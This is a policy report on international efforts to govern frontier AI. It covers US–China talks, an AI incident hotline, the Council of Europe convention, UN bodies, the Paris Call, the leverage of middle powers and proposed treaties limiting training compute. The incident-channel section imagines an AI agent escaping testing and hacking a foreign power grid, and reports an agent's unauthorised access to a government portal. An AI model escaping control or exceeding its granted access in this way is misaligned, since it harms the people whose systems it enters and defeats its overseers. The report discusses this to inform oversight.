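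The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement and would require more of both countries. Neither government wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war, but both can see an advantage in acting faster than an enemy, and Liao says the Chinese military has sought that advantage from AI. Each country would therefore be giving something up if both took the Shenzhen understanding seriously. Both governments published the Lima commitment, so each could hold the other to its wording, whereas the Shenzhen understanding is known only from one official's summary.

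At the White House on 20 November, Trump also said of himself and Xi that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The report, by the American public broadcaster NPR, found no details on what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) had made the stronger claim a day earlier that the presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails". That phrase comes from an NBC interview in which Trump also said that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum. The NPR report better supports the general claim, but both reports rest on Trump's word. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the whole relationship, according to The Straits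 Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Trump and Xi most likely agreed that some rules would be good and left the rest for later. Even that is notable, because in the same week Trump told the APEC leaders he would allow nothing that controlled or stifled "SI". He seems to distinguish between rules the world imposes on him and rules he makes with Xi, though he hasn't yet had to accept a rule that requires him to give something up.

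### What an incident channel can and cannot do

Berkowitz reported that some people have likened the AI incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments signed a memorandum that set up the "red telephone", which was actually a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. An annex specified the cable route, a backup radio route and the machines at each end. The link was working by the end of August.

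President Johnson used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson sent aircraft to help it. He told the Soviet leaders over the hotline where the aircraft were going and why, so that they would not think the United States was entering the war.

An AI channel could do the same job. Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, and it escapes and breaks into the computers of an American power company. (An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.) The Chinese company has to notice the escape and tell its government. Officials in Beijing then have to decide that it is serious enough to report and send a message explaining what the agent is, what it has reached and how to stop it. American officials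 compare the message with what they can see on the power company's network. If the two match, they can treat the intrusion as an accident, shut the agent out and hold off on retaliating. Without the message, they would have to guess whether China was attacking the power grid.

A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina also warned that one country could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. She thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries was unrealistic and recommended narrow measures, including communication about incidents.

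As Berkowitz pointed out, nobody has said publicly which incidents would call for a message or what it would have to contain. The government that ought to send it also has good reasons to keep quiet, since a report would reveal what the escaped model can do and which safeguards failed, and would give a rival a grievance. The September texts on AI don't require either government to notify the other of an accident. The 1963 memorandum likewise gave each side a way to send warnings without requiring any. The United States and the Soviet Union added a requirement only in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon.

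Another problem is that the other side might not believe an honest warning. In 1967 the Soviet Union could watch American aircraft for itself, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether a cyberattack was an accident, and a government that had attacked on purpose could call it a malfunction. The other side might also not answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

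Even a channel that worked perfectly would not slow the AI race. The Soviet Union had a few thousand nuclear warheads when its hotline with the United States opened in 1963, and roughly 40,000 by the mid-1980s. The first treaty to limit US and Soviet long-range missiles came in 1972. A government warned of an accident still would not know whether its rival was about to start a larger training run, so the warning would give neither side a reason to hold back.

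The channel could matter more than this if it helped the two governments agree on how likely a catastrophe is, because a limit is harder to trust when they disagree. Honest reports about dangerous incidents would give both governments some of the same evidence and might bring their estimates closer together. This argument is hopeful, and it depends on both governments reporting incidents that embarrass them.

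### What does China want?

Chinese leaders talk about AI risk more readily than Trump does. In Washington, Xi proposed that the two countries "guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", and in Shenzhen he raised human control of AI again. But Chinese officials pair these warnings with a commitment to development, and they haven't offered to slow down.

ChinaTechNews reports that the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed Dario Amodei's call for slower development as "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage. The account is second-hand, but it makes a Chinese offer to slow down look unlikely for now. The reported reaction was to a plan from an American executive who also argued that China should not become the dominant AI power. China might respond differently to an equal limit on both countries, which Washington has not proposed.

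Trump called the same warnings a conspiracy that helped China, while the Chinese side called them a trick that helped the United States. They can't both be right about who would gain, and both could be wrong. If each government assumes that the other wants restraint only to gain an advantage, even a fair proposal will look suspicious.

China's interest in the talks has much to do with its wider relationship with the United States. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that Chinese officials under Biden seemed to treat the AI dialogue as a "cooperation pillar" that helped stabilise relations, somewhat like the earlier climate talks. The American side cared more about managing specific security risks. Beijing may have a similar motive in 2026. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in a Bloomberg report republished by The Straits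 Times that "Trump is Xi's best option" because others in the Trump administration want tougher controls on chips. On this view, talking about AI is worthwhile for Beijing because it keeps Trump friendly, even if the talks achieve little.

The talks also give China equal status, which suits a government that is promoting its own world AI organisation. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators argued that Trump wanted talks because he feared China was gaining the advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). They cited the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries in July. This argument is partly propaganda, but a government that believes its position is improving has less reason to accept an agreement that freezes it.

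China's position in chips is weaker. Bessent told CNBC that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own. A limit on frontier development would therefore stop the United States from pulling further ahead, but it might also fix China in second place, with American inspectors checking its compliance. Chinese negotiators would probably want something in return, most obviously access to better chips, but American officials were moving away from granting it.

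### Chips and the trade truce

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. The interim rule restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers and increases scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Remote access matters because a Chinese developer can train a model on chips it rents in a data centre abroad. Chinese buyers could still purchase chips as advanced as Nvidia's H200 with a licence, although Bessent said they were ordering few.

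The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, as Mint also reported. Bessent was therefore running the talks on shared AI risks while his department helped write the restrictions on China's AI industry. He sees no contradiction, and said on 20 November that American laboratories must "maintain their substantial lead" because "they are our shield" against foreign AI. He added that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

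He is largely right about the military understanding. A country can keep a human in charge of its weapons, and may want to for its own safety, while trying to beat its rival at everything else. But the argument doesn't apply to a limit on development, because a limit would restrain the lead that Bessent calls a shield. Whatever export controls can achieve as a strategy, the chip rule's immediate effect is to make trust harder in the talks, because it gives Chinese officials new evidence for their belief that American talk of safety is a way of holding China back.

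China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days, and China has some strong ones available. Chinese companies dominate the supply of rare earths, metals used in many electronic parts and magnets, and Beijing had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November. Garcia Herrero thought that new limits on rare earths would destroy the trade truce, under which the two countries had held back tariffs and export restrictions. The truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

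An easier way to retaliate would be to cancel the AI talks, and China has cancelled similar talks before. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces have met since 1998 to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. It concludes that such talks can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Yet in August 2022 China cancelled meetings under that agreement to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in 2024. The AI dialogue is much newer and is part of the trade talks, so it is probably easier to disrupt.

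The pressure may help the talks in the short run, because a Chinese government that fears more controls has a reason to keep Trump negotiating. But the truce expires a week after a new Congress takes office, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects its Democratic members to push for stricter controls on advanced chips. If the truce collapses in January, the officials who run the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs and minerals.

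As of early December, Trump and Xi planned to hold their fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the American hosts had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for the two presidents to meet. At the summit, Trump and Xi still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce, which may leave little time to decide what their joint AI guardrails are.

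## What can other governments do without Washington?

Other governments have acted without waiting for the United States. Between September and November 2026, leaders from 20 countries called for an international institution to oversee frontier AI, six governments and ten companies signed safety commitments in Paris, and the UN Secretary-General asked member states to agree on how to manage AI risks together. There is also an AI treaty, which the Biden administration signed. But none of these initiatives limits what anyone may build, and China has stayed out of several too.

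| Initiative | Does it bind states? | Does it reach frontier development? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes, once in force | Barely, because it exempts most research |
| UN scientific panel (2025) | No | It assesses evidence but sets no rules |
| UN Global Dialogue (2025) | No | Discussion only |
| China's proposed AI organisation (2025) | China has proposed no binding limits | Not as proposed |
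| Leaders' call for an AI institution (September 2026) | No | Only if states create the institution and the main AI powers join |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | No | Partly, through companies' voluntary promises |
| Bridgetown call (November 2026) | No | It asks for independent tests of advanced models |
| Geneva summit (due June 2027) | Probably not | Unknown |

### The one treaty that exists

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted its convention on AI in May 2024. The United States was one of 11 non-member states that helped draft it, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature. The convention is a good test of what a binding AI treaty can do and how quickly it can take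 effect.

The treaty's parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to apply principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy, and give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights. They must also assess risks and, where appropriate, require tests before anyone first uses a system. If a government considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, it has to assess whether to ban it. The parties report to a regular conference, which has no power to punish them.

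The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, explains in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) that the convention covers the design and development of AI as well as its use. However, the exemptions remove most of what a treaty on AI development would need. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

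A company training its next model in its own data centre would usually fall within the research exemption, even if the model were extremely dangerous. The exception for risky testing might cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test. But a government could be sure the exception applied only after something had gone wrong or nearly gone wrong.

The treaty also treats private companies more lightly than public bodies. Each party can apply the convention's principles to companies directly or deal with them by "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that, so far, the EU and Norway have chosen to apply the principles to companies, the EU through its own AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. If the United States ever ratified, it could make the same choice as Ukraine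 and decide for itself which measures were appropriate.

The convention will not bind anyone until five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Dutch records listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council of Europe counts all of the G7 large democracies as signatories, since the EU signed on behalf of France, Germany and Italy. Because the EU is not a Council member, four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them Council members. Even if the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the convention's waiting period would delay its start until April 2027.

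The convention can take effect without American ratification, so the Trump administration isn't preventing it. Norway and Britain signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but two years after the convention opened for signature, none of the four had ratified it. Several of these governments have since asked for stronger international oversight of AI. They could help bring the oversight they already agreed to into force by ratifying the convention.

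The first ratification came 20 months after the signing ceremony, and such a delay matters more for AI than for most subjects. If the length of task that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four months, it grows 32-fold in that time. A treaty on people's rights can remain useful despite this growth, because it still applies to discrimination by newer models, but one that sets a technical limit would need a much faster procedure.

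### The UN's panel, its Dialogue and Bridgetown

The UN has many more members than the Council of Europe and has asked less of them. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, which created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments, companies and researchers hold discussions, and the chairs then write a summary. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

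The United States let the resolution pass but later opposed the resulting panel. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China and most of America's allies voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The defeat had few practical consequences, since the panel has no power over American companies and can continue its work despite American opposition.

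The panel could still bring governments' estimates of the risk closer together, which would make a treaty easier to reach. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the climate, published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later. But emissions kept rising, so agreement on the science is not enough. The AI panel also has a harder job than climate scientists, who can measure the temperature themselves, because a few companies hold much of the best evidence on frontier models.

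Governments held the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before been involved in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. These countries have a good claim to be heard because they will live with whatever American and Chinese companies build. But their presence also shifts the agenda towards access, languages and training, which matter a great deal to them and have little to do with a race to superintelligence.

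The same mixture of concerns came up at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted on 23 November. The scientific panel held its second meeting alongside the summit (WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026)). Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a framework for AI risk management, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He wanted independent testers to examine advanced models, and he wanted governments to report serious incidents across borders. In his opening speech, he also asked for comparable assessments and common terminology, but not a "one-size-fits-all model" (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)).

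Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. He said it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Gill cited a World Bank report that counted 500 incident response teams in rich countries and six in low-income ones. If an escaped AI agent attacked banks all over the world, many governments would have very little help in responding.

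Money and great-power support are both missing. Guterres has proposed a fund to help poorer countries build their AI capacity, initially targeting about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung found no donors named in the hosts' declaration and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that he said he would advise his successor to pay special attention to control of AI.

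A year is also very little time by UN standards. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended the talks to 2028. A voluntary framework should be quicker to negotiate, since it wouldn't require anyone to give up a weapon, but for the same reason it would do little to slow a race.

### A call for an agency

Norway and Finland launched a more ambitious statement at the UN on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists its first 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. By November, according to Gill, 32 states and the Commission supported the statement.

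The leaders asked companies for mandatory pre-release tests and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

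The call includes verification and capability thresholds, which makes it the closest a large group of governments has come to endorsing part of a development treaty. But it is not binding, creates no agency and doesn't define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). It also includes no request to slow down (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Neither the United States nor China signed it.

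The comparison with the IAEA shows why the absence of the United States and China matters so much. Most of the agency's inspections check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the facilities they choose. An AI agency built the same way, without the United States and China, would inspect countries that have no frontier developers. To reduce the danger, it would have to inspect the countries that are ahead, which have the most to hide and are best able to refuse.

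One of the proposed functions could work without Washington's consent. If a company sells a model in Europe, a European institute can test it, and an agency could call governments together if the model crossed a threshold. The governments would then at least discuss the same evidence at the same time. But the warning would come after release, when the company had probably begun work on something more powerful.

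Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks pursuing a worldwide agreement is a distraction, because negotiations would take years while AI companies carried on. He argues that societies are losing control of those companies rather than of the technology. He would rather see European and American authorities enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

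The record of the Council of Europe's convention supports him on timing. Enforcing existing law would also help against the harms that AI systems already cause, and governments can do it while they negotiate a treaty. But punishment comes after a crime, and an accident that ended human control of AI might leave nobody able to punish anyone. The threat of prison could still make executives more careful beforehand, but American authorities are best placed to make that threat to most of them, so this approach still depends on Washington.

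### The companies sign in Paris

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France tried a different approach by asking the companies to sign alongside governments. About 50 people joined a meeting held partly by video, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the resulting text, better known as the Paris Call. Its signatories said they wanted advanced AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

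ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes the commitments, which are quite specific for a document of this kind. Governments, developers and researchers would create a common framework for evaluating models, with special attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and to loss of control. They would publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public collection. Developers would disclose the known risks of their systems, let qualified outsiders evaluate them and build in ways to shut them down. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

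Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first six governments to sign the Paris Call. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face (Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle*, 2026). Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The call therefore covers two of the leading American developers even though their government has not signed. Bessent joined the meeting, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, so the administration was at least willing to listen.

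Google, Meta and the Chinese government had not signed the Paris Call when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported on its launch, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. In this respect the Paris Call was a step backwards from the 2024 Seoul company pledge, which Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu signed. Companies that signed the Seoul pledge also promised to stop in the extreme case, whereas under the Paris Call commitments that ABC Color listed, a company would test a dangerous model, report on it and be able to switch it off.

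The French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's announcement. Macron seems to see the problem, because he told the Bridgetown summit that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles. If governments made this a law, the Paris Call would be more than a promise, because a company that refused to sign would lose customers.

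### China's organisation and the next summit

China has offered countries an alternative forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and Xi promoted to the Pacific economies a few months later. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way to share technology, align rules and help developing countries catch up. Those aims would appeal to many of the governments that came to Geneva in July, especially those that cannot afford American systems.

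Joining could give middle powers, meaning states with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier developer of their own, a regular way to raise safety with the Chinese government, which is hard to do through Western groups. But an organisation headquartered in Shanghai would probably struggle to inspect Chinese laboratories, and nothing in the proposal requires China to slow down. Joining would also confirm the American suspicion that global AI governance is a Chinese project. A government that wanted a treaty between Washington and Beijing might do better to stay on good terms with both without choosing either one's institution.

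The next in the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley is due in Geneva in June 2027. Its hosts face a trade-off, exposed by the last two summits, between coordinated governance and American support. The Paris summit of February 2025 asked for coordinated governance and lost American support. The United States did endorse the New Delhi declaration, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, said this showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more positive about New Delhi. He thought it mattered that there were any commitments at all, and wanted countries to make them binding.

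Voluntary rules can develop into binding ones, as Russell describes, and they have done so in other fields of international law. The AI summits have not made that progress so far, since the New Delhi declaration did not build on the work begun at Bletchley and Seoul. If the Swiss hosts want a full list of signatories in 2027, they will be under the same pressure to ask for very little.

### How much leverage do middle powers have?

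Middle powers' most obvious leverage over American developers is their customers. By Kratsios's own figures, most users of the leading American AI platforms live abroad. A group of governments could agree that no company may sell a frontier model to their citizens until an approved tester has examined it and an auditor has checked the company's safety practices. Each government would write the same condition into its own law, so they would need no new treaty or American permission.

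Whether a company complied would depend on what the condition cost. If the group accounted for 30 per cent of a developer's sales, and testing and audits cost 1 per cent, the developer would comply. If the group demanded a year's pause in training, and the developer expected this to cost half its future sales because rivals would overtake it, it would rather lose the 30 per cent. A pause would cost less if every serious rival sold in the same markets and had to pause too, but the cost would stay high if some rivals could do without those customers. Governments can therefore probably use market access to secure tests and audits, but it is a weak way to secure restraint.

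The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this group. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Because a developer usually sells much the same model everywhere, a change made for Europeans can also benefit people in Brazil or Japan.

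Some evidence suggests that companies respond to this sort of pressure. Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline there at the end of March 2023. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. But companies can also respond by withholding products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a new model in the EU because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. Italy had asked for fairly easy changes to one product, whereas Meta faced uncertainty about its whole line of models.

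Market size also affects what governments can demand from AI developers. Mottley wants buyers to have the right to switch off an AI system they have bought, and laboratories to pay if one of their agents hacks a Barbadian bank. Those terms seem reasonable, but a developer could lose every customer in Barbados with little effect on its business. It would have much more to lose if the EU's 27 countries and the other supporters of the leaders' call asked for the same terms together. Macron can't arrange this alone either, because the EU makes most of the rules for its single market, and dpa-AFX found no official EU representatives on the list for his Paris meeting.

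#### The chip supply chain

Some middle powers also control parts of the chip supply chain that AI developers cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. If the Netherlands blocked exports of these machines, nobody could replace them for years. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print the chips, two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwanese factories produce most of the chips themselves.

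These governments could in principle refuse to supply anyone who built data centres outside an inspection system, but they have mostly used their position to help the United States. The Dutch government restricted ASML's exports to China in 2023 after American pressure. Japan and South Korea signed the American-led supply chain declaration in San Francisco in November 2026, and so promised to protect the supply of goods that they would need to threaten to cut off.

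The United States has strong ways to respond. ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, including a light source developed in California, and American export rules reach many foreign products made with American technology. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also depend on American military support. A Taiwanese government that cut off Nvidia to slow down AI would recklessly risk its own security.

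Even a successful embargo would work slowly. Developers would keep the chips they had, and factories would keep using their installed machines, at least until those needed parts and repairs. It would mostly affect how fast computing power grew over several years. That could be valuable if governments acted early, but nearly useless if a months-long takeoff had already begun.

#### Sharing the testers

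Pooling safety institutes is less dramatic and more likely to happen. Several governments have created public institutes that test frontier models, and a network now connects them. The Paris signatories want to use the network's work for their common evaluation framework, ABC Color reported. According to Libnanews, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the UK AI Security Institute's expertise, and Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wanted closer exchanges on assessing risk.

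Most countries can't afford to test every new model themselves, and companies don't want to repeat similar tests for thirty governments. If one institute tested for cyberattacks, another tested for biological weapons, and all the governments accepted the results, countries would have fewer tests to run and companies would have fewer to repeat. Countries could then add tests that only they would think of. According to Berliner Zeitung, Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safeguard that works in English may therefore deserve less trust in other languages.

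A testing institute can buy access to a model after release, but it needs permission to examine an unreleased one in San Francisco or Hangzhou. British and American officials tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release in late 2024 because the companies let them. The developers who signed the Paris Call have promised to make independent evaluation easier. Governments could make this a condition of sale, so that the testers' expertise and the size of the market would reinforce each other.

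#### What Washington can do about it

The United States can retaliate against governments that do any of this. Canada had planned to collect a tax on large technology companies from 30 June 2025, most of it from American ones. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and the Canadian government dropped it two days later. That August he threatened new tariffs and limits on access to American chips for countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. A law requiring audits of frontier models would mostly affect American companies, so he would very likely see it as discriminatory too.

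Canada has since signed both the leaders' call and the Paris Call, so its government has not given up on AI rules. But neither document costs an American company money unless it chooses to comply. Canada's experience suggests that a middle power acting alone will give way when the cost to its exporters is high enough. The EU is larger and could retaliate in kind, though some of its members also depend on American troops. Any group of governments would need to agree in advance to share the losses when Washington penalized one of them, and nothing signed in 2026 includes such a promise.

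As companies, hospitals and ministries build their work around American models, a government loses more if a supplier leaves. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada could replace some of what was lost, though not the most capable systems. Customers might also turn to Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are published, so that anyone can download and run them. A strict condition on sales could then push customers towards the models that governments find hardest to control.

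Many middle powers are also trying to benefit from the boom they want to regulate. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the leaders' call in September and the American supply chain declaration in November. The two do not formally conflict, and a small country has good reasons to keep several partners. But if a rule on frontier development forced these governments to choose between oversight and American chips, their support for oversight would probably weaken.

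Other governments are limited most by where the developers are. Guterres complained at Bridgetown that the capacity to weaponise AI is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, and so is frontier development. Conditions on sales apply only when a company sells something, and during a takeoff a developer might use its best model mainly to build the next one, inside its own data centres, and sell nothing until the process was well advanced. European testers might then have no product to examine when testing mattered most.

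A middle power that wants to influence a takeoff must therefore do most of its work beforehand. It can help define dangerous capabilities, train inspectors that both Washington and Beijing might accept, and agree with other countries on how to respond when one of them loses trade for insisting on tests. American and Chinese officials could adopt those tests and definitions later without conceding that other countries had governed them. Ratifying the convention that many of these governments signed in 2024 and 2025 would be an easy way to show that they are serious about this work.

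## What would a treaty limiting advanced AI contain?

Governments have not begun to negotiate a limit on frontier AI, but researchers have proposed several. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty of 15 articles. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, and they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

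*AI 2040*, which most people call Plan A, aims for a slowdown. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for its earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026. Plan A is a year-by-year story, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and move on to superintelligence in 2040.

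The "conditional AI safety treaty" that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 would be less restrictive and would let developers train very large models as long as they passed audits.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden? | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that would make general AI more capable | AI above a ceiling that both countries raise together, and runaway automated AI research | Nothing in advance, but large training runs need audits |
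| Who must join? | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | The United States and China, then other states | States that will give safety institutes power over developers |
| Who decides? | A US–China council in which each has a veto | National regulators, with the two presidents settling disputes | An international network of safety institutes |
| How does it end? | When the council agrees that superintelligence would be safe | With superintelligence from 2040, if researchers have made it safe | Each pause ends when the risk is acceptable |

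### What would each design forbid?

The MIRI draft sets rules for training runs based on how much computation they use. A company could use up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it would have to show its code and data to a technical body, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. Larger runs would be illegal. For *post-training*, which is further training of an existing model, the legal limit would be 10^23 FLOP.

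Companies had already exceeded these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above their limit. People could keep using those models, so ChatGPT would remain available but stop improving much. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

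Owners would also have to declare any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP of training but two years to reach the main limit of 10^24, so it would be impractical to break that limit using undeclared chips. Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters and move them into declared facilities.

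The most unusual clauses restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach work that the technical body had prohibited. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on compute would fail without these restrictions.

Under Plan A, each country would declare its computing infrastructure, and everyone would then pause new training while the governments negotiate. According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, training would resume under "Total Research Transparency", which would require companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, though they would keep the weights secret. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the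 scenario, describes a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate and time. The plan has no fixed limit on the size of a training run. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would also prohibit rapid "intelligence explosions", in which automated AI research quickly produces ever more capable systems.

The conditional treaty relies on judgement instead. Once a training run passed a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. Safety institutes could order a pause if they found the risk unacceptable. If a company's models turned out to be safe, this treaty would cost it much less than the MIRI draft would.

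Nobody can yet test for safety with much confidence. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a question's wording can change the result a lot, and that the UK's institute doesn't think its tests can certify a system as safe. They also cite an argument by the researcher Righetti that passing a test for a dangerous ability does not prove a model dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well and still be little help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. So an institute would often have to decide on ambiguous evidence, while a company lost money every day it waited. Much would depend on whether the company had to prove its model safe or the institute had to prove it unsafe.

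### One training run under three treaties

President Biden's order made companies report to the government if they trained a general-purpose model with at least 10^26 FLOP. Under the MIRI paper's assumptions about how efficiently chips run, 10,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP of training in about four months.

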